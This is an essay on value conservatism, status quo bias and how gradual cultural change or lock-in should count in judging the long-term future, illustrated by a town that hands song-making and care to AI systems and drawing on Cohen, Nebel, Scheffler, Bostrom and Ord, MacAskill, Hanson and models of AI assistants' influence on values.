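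## Is there reason to keep what is valuable instead of replacing it with something better?

Suppose the town's first generation held a fair vote, planned regular reviews, and was right that the new way of life would be slightly better. Someone could still object that the town already had something good and should have kept it. This objection is supported by value conservatism, which holds that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if something better could replace it.

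### Cohen's bias towards what exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist, gave the best-known defence of the view that there is reason to keep what is valuable instead of replacing it with something better. Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings explains that Cohen was responding to a proposal that his college, All Souls in Oxford, accept outside funding. He wanted the college to stay as it was.

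*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) distinguishes between valuing a thing as the particular thing it is and valuing it only for the value it holds. Cohen thinks a sculptor who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", which can be thrown away once another holds more. In another of his examples, one person adds something worth 5 to the world without destroying anything, while another destroys something worth 5 to add something worth 10. The total rises by 5 either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, but Cohen prefers the first because it destroys nothing.

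Cohen offers three grounds for this bias. First, a thing can have particular value, which gives people reason to care about it as the thing it is. Second, it can have personal value through its relation to someone, as his favourite pencil eraser did for him. Third, people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own aims. In the town, the first ground would protect the funeral songs because they are good, and the second because they are the town's own. The third would count against checking every custom to see whether a machine could improve on it.

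The bias is not absolute, so a much better replacement can justify a loss. Cohen doesn't say how much better the replacement has to be. A blog post, *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer.

Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection Otsuka edited, points out difficulties that arise whatever the answer is. Let x be the value of an existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x has because it exists. Then one should replace x only if

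y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose the old way of life is worth 10 and has an extra weight of 3. The town should then refuse a new way of life worth 12 and accept one worth 14. Refusing the one worth 12 means giving up an improvement of 2, and Cohen himself calls conservatism "an expensive taste".

But once the town has adopted the new way of life, that way of life exists too. If it also gains an extra 3 for existing, its value rises from 12 to 15, compared with 13 for the old way. The first generation should then regret the change in advance, while the fourth should be glad of it. If the council added the extra 3 to both ways of life from the start, the additions would cancel out and the bias would make no difference.

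Another problem is that the rule would allow the one-year town's sudden change but forbid a slow change to the same result. A town offered the way of life worth 14 directly should accept it. A town offered the one worth 12 first should refuse, and if it accepted by mistake, it should then refuse the one worth 14, which adds only 2 more. A conservative could avoid this by counting only half the extra weight against a step that destroys only half of the old way of life. Bader suggests a more thorough remedy, which is to stop adding units to the value of existing things and instead hold that they have a status people should respect.

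### Historical value as a rival explanation

Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, may not need Cohen's bias. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value, much as Kagan does for the pen Lincoln used. An old statue has a history that its replacement lacks, so the replacement may not be better. Suppose the town's funeral songs are worth 10 for how they sound and 4 for the generations who have sung them. Replacing them with machine-made songs worth 12 would then reduce the total value from 14 to 12.

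Sass thinks this may leave something unexplained, because people may feel they have more reason to preserve a historic thing than its value alone would suggest. A conservative can explain this extra reason as respect for a cultural heritage, or as part of the virtue of having the right connection to it.

Things with little history would be a good test of the two explanations. If a few neighbours invented a new way of mourning last year, historical value gives hardly any reason to keep it, but Cohen's bias already applies. Most people would probably be somewhat reluctant to replace it, though much less reluctant than they would be to replace a custom their great-grandparents followed.

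### Nebel's three versions

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, calls Cohen's view existential conservatism because it protects anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake. He agrees that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but doubts that this gives them a reason to refuse replacements. Suppose a collector loves a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it but gains another of her dresses that is just as valuable. The collector does not obviously have more to regret than someone who loses one ten-dollar bill and finds another.

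The view also protects too much. Nobody has reason to keep a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. And the view gives no reason to restore what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls has started hosting children's birthday parties and become a Christian rock record label, and can now change back. Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle protects the college as it is now. In the town's fourth generation, the principle would likewise protect funerals with machine-made music, if these had some value of their own, and would give no reason to bring back the singers.

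According to the second version, Samuel Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism, people have reason to keep valuable things that they themselves value. Someone can recognise that opera is valuable without caring about it. Caring involves attachment, and in Scheffler's view people can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet, so an existing thing has an advantage over its possible replacement. This version deals better with sandcastles, which people love partly because they don't last, and with All Souls, since people might still be attached to the old college.

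It can also explain why people might regret losing a capacity. Nebel gives the example of people who lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. They might reasonably regret the loss even if they felt better overall, because they were attached to sexual pleasure. Similarly, a singer could regret losing the ability to compose, however much she enjoyed the machine's songs.

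Nebel's main objection is that attitudinal conservatism protects too little. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but thinks it would be wrong to let them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it. He says the same of great paintings that nobody appreciates and planets that nobody has visited.

Nebel's own version, object-affecting conservatism, starts from things that are worth caring about for their own sake. We have reason to want such things to fare well, and so to preserve them when that would be good for them. This clearly applies to people, and Nebel is inclined to extend it to artworks, friendships and ecosystems. A merely possible replacement has no such claim, because on a widely held view nothing is better off for having come into existence. The view may not support preserving a chalk drawing forever, since the drawing may not benefit from that. It also gives no reason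 to preserve a pleasure for its own sake, because nothing is good or bad for the pleasure itself, only for the person who feels it. Restoring a lost thing may be good for it, although its replacement may have a claim too.

This avoids the problems if things can go well or badly for a painting or a practice, and not only for the people who enjoy it. Many readers will doubt that they can, and Nebel doesn't insist on it. But anyone who thinks that only sentient beings can fare well or badly will find no reason in his view to save song-making.

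| Version | Does the first generation have reason to keep song-making? | Does the fourth have reason to revive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | Yes, if it is valuable for its own sake | No |
| Attitudinal | Yes, if they value it | No, because nobody is attached to it |
| Object-affecting | Yes, if continuing is good for the practice | Possibly, if revival would be good for it |

Quigley (2024) replies in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that the All Souls case is a poor test of conservatism, because the new college is plainly worse than the old one and anybody would want to change it back. A good test needs a replacement that is at least as good as the original. Quigley thinks a theory based on attachment handles such cases best, because attachment to a lost thing gradually fades and attachment to its successor grows.

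Quigley also argues that people should not train themselves out of their attachments. Someone always ready to exchange a spouse for a slightly better one would probably never be content, so some willingness to accept what one has makes life go better. This is a sensible defence of the bias, but its force depends on how attached a person already is. In the town, it would give an old singer a strong reason to want the songs back, her granddaughter a weak one, and the fourth generation none.

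### Attachment and future generations

In *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, Scheffler (2017) argues that attachment is one of the best bases for caring about people who don't exist yet. Philosophers often say that we should care about future people impartially, because their welfare matters as much as anyone's. Scheffler thinks this overlooks many of our reasons, which come from love, interest, value and reciprocity, and all depend on what we already care about. A woman who loves mathematics, for example, has a reason to want people to do it long after she dies. Wanting to keep what we value therefore leads us to care about the future, because someone has to carry it on.

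Hilary Greaves objects that much of what Scheffler says only describes how people care about future generations. Where he does give reasons, she thinks they depend on the ordinary moral fact that future people matter. One could reply that a mother's reasons to care for her son don't all come from the general importance of children. But then her reasons might not persuade anyone who lacked her attachment.

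People may be attached to humanity itself. Most of them probably love it as a species that has kept up languages, religions, jokes and family histories, and whose members have found meaning in them, rather than simply as the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Humanity in this sense could decline even while everyone's basic needs were met, if comfort discouraged people from creating anything, a worry found in Nietzsche. Loving it is a reason to want later generations to exist and flourish, but not directly a reason to care about each future person.

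Concern of this kind seems to weaken if successors drop the attachments it depends on. A first-generation singer would have one less reason to care about the fourth generation because its members no longer make songs. She would still have many other reasons, since they love their families and hold funerals for their dead. Similarly, a grandmother usually still loves a grandchild who leaves her church.

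Scheffler also values humanity's creativity, so he doesn't want the future to copy the present. If the fourth generation had given up songs for some new art of its own, it would be carrying on the creativity he values. The town is a harder case because machines do so much of its creative work.

Even if our successors shared nothing that anyone now cares about, there would still be reason not to leave them in misery, because pain is bad for whoever feels it. Attachment can't explain this reason, so it can't be the whole basis of concern for the future. Scheffler allows that there may be impartial reasons as well. Attachment can still explain why someone who wishes future people well could be disappointed to learn that they will be happy but have no interest in anything she loves.

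### The reversal test

A preference for existing things could also be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they describe, California electricity customers chose between combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and so did 58% of those with unreliable service. In each group, fewer than 6% chose what the other group had. Emotional attachment to their power supply is unlikely to explain all of these preferences.

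The test is to ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Most amounts could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other, so it would be a coincidence if the present one couldn't. Bostrom and Ord apply this to human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise but hardly anyone would want to lower.

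In the town, the quantity could be how much people do unaided. Suppose a first-generation woman objects to handing song-making over to AI systems. If she wouldn't also like the town to do more for itself, perhaps by weaving cloth and setting broken bones, she has to explain why her generation does exactly the right amount. But she might well say that people should sing more than they do, and then the test gives no reason to suspect her of bias about singing.

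Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify the present amount:

- Evolution may have adjusted it to suit us.
- The change may cost more than it is worth.
- It may risk a large loss for a small gain.
- It may create better lives without benefiting anyone who exists now or will exist anyway.

They think all four fail for intelligence. For example, evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, often in conditions unlike ours. The costs of a transition also end, while its benefits continue. The argument from risk is stronger for the town, because a town without teachers or nurses would find it harder to recover from a mistake, whereas greater intelligence might help people deal with unexpected problems.

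Bostrom and Ord point out that the test is also less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of amounts is more likely to include a peak in value. It is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who opposes one more AI tutor than to someone who opposes the whole change over four generations.

### The double reversal test

A second version of the test deals with the drawbacks of making a change. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. People take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Almost nobody would poison the water again to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any accident, so Bostrom and Ord conclude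 that doing so would have been good too.

A similar case might arise in the town if most of its young adults left to work elsewhere. The people who stayed would have much more nursing and letter-writing to do, so the council would bring in AI systems to do the extra work. When the young adults returned years later, the town could keep all the systems and do less for itself than ever before. The test implies that anyone who would keep them should accept that introducing them would have been good even if nobody had left.

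An opponent of delegation could reasonably answer that the town should switch some of them off so that the returning sons and daughters can help look after their own parents. This is much less absurd than poisoning the water, because it needn't damage anyone's abilities and would let people practise them. The double test is therefore weaker against her than against someone who opposes greater intelligence. But she has to mean it, and accept that some people would lose a convenience they had come to rely on.

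### How a value conservative can answer

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives value conservatives a more direct answer to the reversal test. People can have reason to prefer the present amount of a trait, even if it isn't the best amount, because a change in either direction might damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because other reasons may outweigh the conservative one. Even someone who had a conservative reason to regret becoming more intelligent would have much stronger reasons not to poison the water.

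The reason to keep what is valuable applies only to things that are valuable for their own sake. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption. People there already drive on the left, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to refuse. In the Book of Job, however, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, and Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. Song-making lies somewhere between the two. It matters more to people than which side of the road they drive on, but the loss of a practice doesn't end a life, as the death of a child does.

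Later generations can give the same answer. A fourth-generation councillor could oppose both more AI and a return to singing, arguing that either would damage the town's current way of life. This kind of conservatism can make it reasonable for both generations to keep what they have, but it can't show which of them has the better way of life.

### Conserving something that lives by changing

A curator preserves a statue by preventing changes to it. This doesn't work for song-making, because if people could only repeat the old songs, nobody would be making songs. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices, traditions and cultures as well as objects. But Scheffler points out that cultures are always changing, which raises doubt about whether anyone could conserve one in Cohen's sense.

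The same doubt applies to Cohen's college, All Souls. It is nearly six centuries old and must have changed many times before he arrived, so keeping every detail would preserve only one recent stage of its history. Keeping only its essential features would face the dilemma of essentialism that Patten describes for cultures.

Nebel's object-affecting version helps here because what is good for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. He thinks it may be bad for a conversation to end too soon, but also to drag on after it has achieved its aim. Song-making has no such aim, and new songs and singers are plausibly good for it, even though they change it. On this view, conserving song-making means making sure that people can keep changing it.

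This still requires distinguishing between changing a practice and replacing it. One possible test is whether the change comes from people who know the practice and are trying to do it well. By this test, a singer who borrows a rhythm from abroad helps to conserve song-making, while a system that delivers finished songs does not. A singer who asks the system for rhymes and rejects most of them is still making the song. If she accepts nearly all of them, and next year the tune as well, it becomes hard to say whose song it is. No single song will show when the practice stopped being the singers' own, so anyone who wants to conserve it has to check every few years how much of the work they still do.

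## Counting gradual change in the value of the long-term future

Suppose there was good reason to keep song-making, and the town lost it anyway. Anyone judging the whole future still has to decide how much worse the loss makes it. That depends heavily on what kind of loss it was, because a loss can count in at least five ways.

| How the change counts | What it does to the evaluation | What must be true of the town |
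|---|---|---|
| Lost welfare | Lowers the value of every year in which people live worse lives | People are worse off without hard activities or moral skill, whatever they report |
| Lost final value | Lowers the value of every year without the thing, even if nobody is worse off | Song-making was good for its own sake |
| Lost variety or options | Leaves fewer kinds of good thing, or makes a better future harder to reach | Few other places make songs, or the town can't go back |
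| A wrong in how it happened | Subtracts something for the wrong itself | Drifting into the change, or being steered into it, wronged people |
| A limit on choice | Subtracts nothing, but rules out some ways of reaching a good future | People had a right to decide, and nobody respected it |

A longer future increases some of these losses but not others. Suppose that changing the town without a vote was a wrong as bad as losing 50 units of value once, while the absence of song-making loses 0.1 units a year. The loss from the missing songs reaches 50 units after 500 years and 5,000 units after 50,000 years. Someone who thinks the missing vote matters as much as the missing songs, however long the future lasts, can't treat the missing vote as a single past event. Forethought's essay series deliberately leaves open whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process.

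Evaluators can also easily count one loss twice. When people stop composing, they lose achievements, which may be part of their welfare, and the town loses a practice, which may have final value. Subtracting both is justified only if the practice would have been worth something apart from what it did for the people in it.

### Adding and multiplying

The evaluator must then combine the losses with everything that went well. The simplest method is to add them. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill suggest that value may be more like a product, in which one very low factor makes the result low.

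"No Easy Eutopia" argues against the view that a rich and free society would be nearly as good as any future could be. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything harmless, choose among many cultures and hardly ever suffer. Even this society could have a serious flaw that its members don't notice. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong.

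If the value of a future is the product of several factors, a future that does very badly on one factor falls far short of the best, even if it does well on the others. For example, a world of happy and free clones would lack variety, and a world of many kinds of happy engineered drones would lack autonomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. In another illustration, five factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is then 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

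These numbers illustrate how a product behaves, but they don't show that value is a product. The case for that view rests on examples, such as a person who has good work and close friends but suffers from severe depression. Only one thing is wrong with this person's life, yet its value may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best life.

The choice of method can reverse a priority. Suppose a future scores 1 for welfare, 0.8 for variety and 0.5 for self-direction, meaning how far people steer their own lives and institutions. An evaluator who cares mostly about welfare might give the three weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

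added = (0.8 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.93

multiplied = 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Suppose also that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that extinction scores 0. Eliminating the remaining risk would raise the expected value of the future by a tenth of what a surviving future is worth. Restoring variety and self-direction to 1 would raise it by nine-tenths of a surviving future's shortfall in value.

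| Method | Score if humanity survives | Gain from ending extinction risk | Gain from restoring the lost factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| Added, equal weights | 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| Multiplied, weights used as powers | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Multiplied, no weights | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

If values add with the unequal weights, ending the extinction risk gains about 1.5 times as much as restoring the lost factors. If they simply multiply, it gains less than a thirteenth as much. The weights matter as well as the method. With equal weights, restoring the factors gains more even when values add. Multiplying with the unequal weights (1^0.8 × 0.8^0.1 × 0.5^0.1) gives a result close to the weighted sum. In this simple model, restoring the factors gains more whenever a surviving future scores below the chance of survival, here 0.9, however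 the evaluator reached the score. The model doesn't address which is easier to do, and MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can improve the quality of the future as the best argument against making that improvement the priority.

Multiplying differs most from adding when a factor gets close to zero. With no self-direction, the weighted sum would still be 0.88, but both products would be zero. A zero product seems right for a world without consciousness but wrong for one without song-making, since a happy and curious world without songs is surely worth something. A single practice is better treated as a small part of a factor such as variety or achievement. An evaluator who multiplies therefore needs a reason to think nothing else could make up for losing a given factor.

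### Futures that are worse than nothing

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so it can't represent a future worse than extinction. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds or punish wrongdoers without end. The value of each of these futures belongs well below 0.

The problems get worse if factors can be negative. Suppose welfare is −0.5, because most people are miserable, while variety is 0.8 and self-direction is 0.5. The product is −0.2. If people then gained full variety and self-direction, the product would fall to −0.5, so giving miserable people more control over their lives would count as making the world worse. If two factors were negative, their product would be positive.

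One repair is to multiply the good factors and subtract the bad things separately, so that a future with 0.4 of good and 0.6 of suffering scores −0.2. Moorhouse and MacAskill identify a problem with counting them separately when the value of good things has an upper limit. Suppose a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit, and bad things count the same way. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose more than half of all achievable value because things went badly around just one of them. Letting good and bad things cancel out before applying the limit avoids this. But then adding one happy solar system to a civilisation where good and bad exactly balance across millions of galaxies would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

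The product model therefore works best for comparing futures that are all fairly good, which is how Forethought's series mostly uses it. The town's case fits this use, but the model would be a poor guide to choosing between restoring the town's songs and preventing torture.

### Drift and lock-in

A score for the future also depends on how long a loss lasts. Sceptics argue that the effects of anything people do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade. In his reply, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill favours a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has fallen sharply. A locked-in society may therefore keep changing, for example through an endless cycle of boom and bust.

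MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but argues that this doesn't show the flux will continue, since a roulette ball also keeps moving until it settles. Rulers have always died, and no one could fix the values of the people who came after them. He thinks advanced AI could remove these limits. A government could build an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not strayed from that goal. Rulers could live indefinitely, and people could design their successors' preferences or make their own convictions unshakeable. MacAskill personally estimates that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

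Lock-in can follow drift. A fourth-generation council that liked what the town had drifted into could choose to make it permanent. A loss that would have lasted perhaps a century would then last as long as the town.

MacAskill's case that effects could last is more convincing than his case that anyone can predict which lasting effects would be good. For example, immortal rulers might learn from their mistakes, or they might never admit them. Suppose a society is equally likely to lock in a future worth 0.2 or one worth 0.6. The expected value is 0.4, and learning that lock-in is coming doesn't change it. Lock-in lowers that value only if people would otherwise improve on the result, so the objection to lock-in depends on some confidence that they would use their freedom well.

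### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that free cultural change will go well. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that culture stays useful only if there is enough variety between cultures and enough pressure against bad ones, relative to how fast their surroundings change and how fast cultures drift on their own.

Hanson thinks these conditions held three centuries ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed reluctantly, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and activists are admired for changing it. Peace and wealth also mean that cultures rarely die. Businesses still improve quickly because a firm can try a new method on its own, which nobody can do with a shared norm. Hanson considers falling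 birth rates the clearest sign of trouble. If trends continued, population and innovation would decline, and fertile, inward-looking groups such as the Amish would dominate within a few centuries, since a group that doubles every twenty years grows about a thousandfold in two hundred.

A culture can be adaptive without being good. A cruel society can last for centuries, and Hanson's list of things that may be increasing as people revert to the habits of foragers includes travel, leisure and democracy. Hanson answers that lineages that fail to adapt disappear, and so can't achieve anything else they care about. This makes adaptation necessary for a long future, but it doesn't show that every adaptive culture is worth having. On Hanson's account, the town's longer lives don't help it unless its people also raise enough children or attract newcomers.

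In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson uses drift to question a common fear about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training reveals little about what a powerful AI system will eventually want, so it would probably kill us and create little of value. Hanson replies that selection and culture also shape human descendants unpredictably, so the same argument would count against any descendants who changed. Some readers answer that AI would change faster, but Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than the number of events the creatures experience.

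He is right that a fair evaluation must compare AI-driven change with the change that would have happened anyway. Much of the change in the past was also unchosen. For example, nobody decided that farming should replace hunting across most of the world. But clock time still matters to people whose lives don't speed up with their culture, such as a singer who needs years to train a pupil.

### AI that holds people to their past values

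Personal AI assistants might slow change down instead. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when assistants learn people's values and then influence them. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, represent values as positions in a space. Each person has values V, and the assistant has a picture of them, M. There is also a position E, the values that would serve the person best in present conditions, and it moves over time. For one person with one assistant, the model is

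rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from experience at rate w, which pulls V towards E. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ, so it always reflects the person's past to some extent, and it pulls the person back towards that picture with strength α. If E moves steadily at speed v, the person ends up following it at a constant distance:

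lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The table applies this formula with the paper's default settings for learning, updating and drift (w = 0.05, λ = 0.1, v = 0.002). The last column uses an extension in which institutions also follow what people value, here at a rate of 0.05.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Person's lag | Speed of social change, as a share of what it would be if institutions didn't follow people's values |
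|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1/7 |

The main result is that a stronger fixed pull always increases the combined error of person and assistant. People may not notice, because the distance between a person and the assistant is v/λ, which is 0.02 in every row. The assistant therefore seems to match its user equally well however far both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and use "double stagnation" for the further effect of people held to old values slowing down their institutions too.

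They also model groups that need different values. Suppose one community does best at +1 and another at −1. If social influence is much stronger than learning from experience, both converge on 0, which suits neither. Social influence alone causes this loss of variety. Conditions don't change in this part of the model, so the assistants eventually catch up with their users and have no effect on the result.

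Their remedy is for an assistant to weaken its pull and update faster when its user falls behind. This works well in the simulations, where the assistant can measure the distance to E. But a real assistant would have to guess which values suit the times, and a bad guess could push people in the wrong direction.

The model defines E as where people ought to go and allows the assistant only to hold them back, so the main result, that more pull is worse, follows almost directly from the assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to past values might protect people while human rights were eroding. They also keep the population fixed, so the results apply only within a generation, while most of the town's change happened between generations. If E means whatever suits life with AI systems, then the fourth generation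 has adapted perfectly by that definition.

### Shared advice and moral machines

Assistants can also make people more alike by learning from everyone and advising everyone. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model people who estimate an unknown quantity and consult the same language model. It has already learned from their estimates, but they treat its answer as independent evidence, and so count their own opinions twice. If n people trust the AI to degree t and it trusts each of them to degree s, they become permanently confident in a wrong answer when

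n × s × t > 1

With 100 people, this takes trust of only slightly more than 0.1 in each direction, where 1 means trusting another's estimate as much as one's own. People in the model never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere, as real users do. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT models, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower after some new versions appeared. In other cases variety rose over time, perhaps because people had learned to do more with the tools. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists factors likely to affect the outcome, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how often people act on the advice.

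Well-behaved AI can also cause drift. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are selfish and others cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. An AI system that stops its user from cheating makes the user's promises credible, so conditional cooperators begin to cooperate. But this gives selfish people a material advantage, and the share of conditional cooperators falls until nobody uses the system. The population becomes more selfish even though no one in the model wants it to. When people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can last without this effect, although worse outcomes remain possible.

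### Communities that stop changing

Some people may use AI to avoid drift altogether. Even if advanced AI arrives without a takeover and everyone has enough to live on, media and social movements may become so good at capturing attention that parents are right to fear them, but AI would make them much easier to shut out. A religious community could have thousands of absorbing novels that fit its beliefs, an excellent AI tutor that teaches calculus but never mentions evolution, and software that reads every message its children receive. People in isolated communities have usually missed out on jobs and qualifications, but that matters less if nobody needs to work. If the elders also stopped ageing, they could still be teaching in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

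Thinking carefully about their beliefs may not make such people more open, because many would sooner give up the principle of following the evidence than a belief at the centre of their lives. If one AI system told them they were wrong, they could switch to another. Amish and other traditional communities show that some people do want separation. These communities usually lose some of their young people, though, and we can only guess whether AI could prevent that.

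Such a community complicates any simple preference for preserving culture. It would add to the world's variety, and its culture would continue by Patten's test because it would raise its own children. Yet those children would have almost no chance to discover another way to live. An evaluator who counts only cultures would see a gain, but one who counts each person's options would see a serious loss.

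### Choosing without knowing how to count

Since there is no agreed method of counting, someone acting now has to allow for several. An obvious approach is to average their results, weighting each by how likely the method is to be correct. In the earlier example, ending extinction risk is better by 0.03 if values add with unequal weights, while restoring the lost factors is better by 0.50 if values simply multiply. Restoring the factors therefore has the higher average if the chance that values multiply is above about 6%.

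But this assumes that both methods put the best future and extinction the same distance apart, which neither method requires. If we instead assume that they agree on how much restoring the lost factors is worth, the threshold rises from 6% to about 34%. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem in a choice between a safe option, which very probably leads to a common-sense utopia, and a risky one with a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of a terrible one. Which option is better depends on how they put different moral views on one scale. Averaging therefore can't settle the question alone, which is a reason to look for actions that do reasonably well on several accounts.

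Keeping a change reversible can make it worth trying. Suppose a town's old way of life is worth 10, and the new one has a 60% chance of being worth 12 and a 40% chance of being worth 5. Adopting the new way permanently has an expected value of 9.2, so the town should refuse. If it could return to the old way after finding out, the expected value would be close to 11.2, or 10.7 if keeping some teachers and singers in practice reduced the value by 0.5. But the option to return is worth less if the town might not recognise a bad result. With only an even chance of recognising one, and still counting the 0.5, the expected value would fall to 9.7, and the town should refuse after all.

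Reversibility has other drawbacks. If later people can undo every commitment, they can undo a ban on slavery as easily as a contract for AI tutors. MacAskill's proposed aim, which he calls "viatopia", is a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Keeping existential risk that low may require making some arrangements hard to reverse, such as controls on dangerous weapons. It seems reasonable to demand more evidence for a permanent choice about how people should live than for one that prevents a catastrophe.

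Variety between communities is another hedge. If half of all towns keep their practices and half delegate them to AI, humanity won't make the same mistake everywhere. But when values add across communities, variety alone doesn't raise the expected value. Suppose one way of life is worth 12 and the other 4, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If everyone chooses the same one, the expected value is 8, and an even split gives 8 for certain. Variety raises the expected value if people can compare the two and move, because most of them might then end up with the one worth 12.

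Hanson thinks that splitting the world into many small, insular cultures would help against drift but would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. It could also leave children in some of them at the mercy of their elders. Communities that differ but let people visit, leave and report what they found would keep more of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. But they would tend to grow more alike, so they might need to protect a few differences, for example by paying for schools where people do all the teaching.

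Neither hedge would satisfy someone who thinks a change needs the consent of the people it affects. To them, a reversible experiment on people who never agreed to it is wrong even if it has the highest expected value on every method of counting. They would compare values only among changes that the people affected could accept or refuse. A town could do much of this by asking families before each trial and keeping a human alternative for those who decline. It can't ask people who haven't been born, but it can keep the alternative available until they are old enough to choose.
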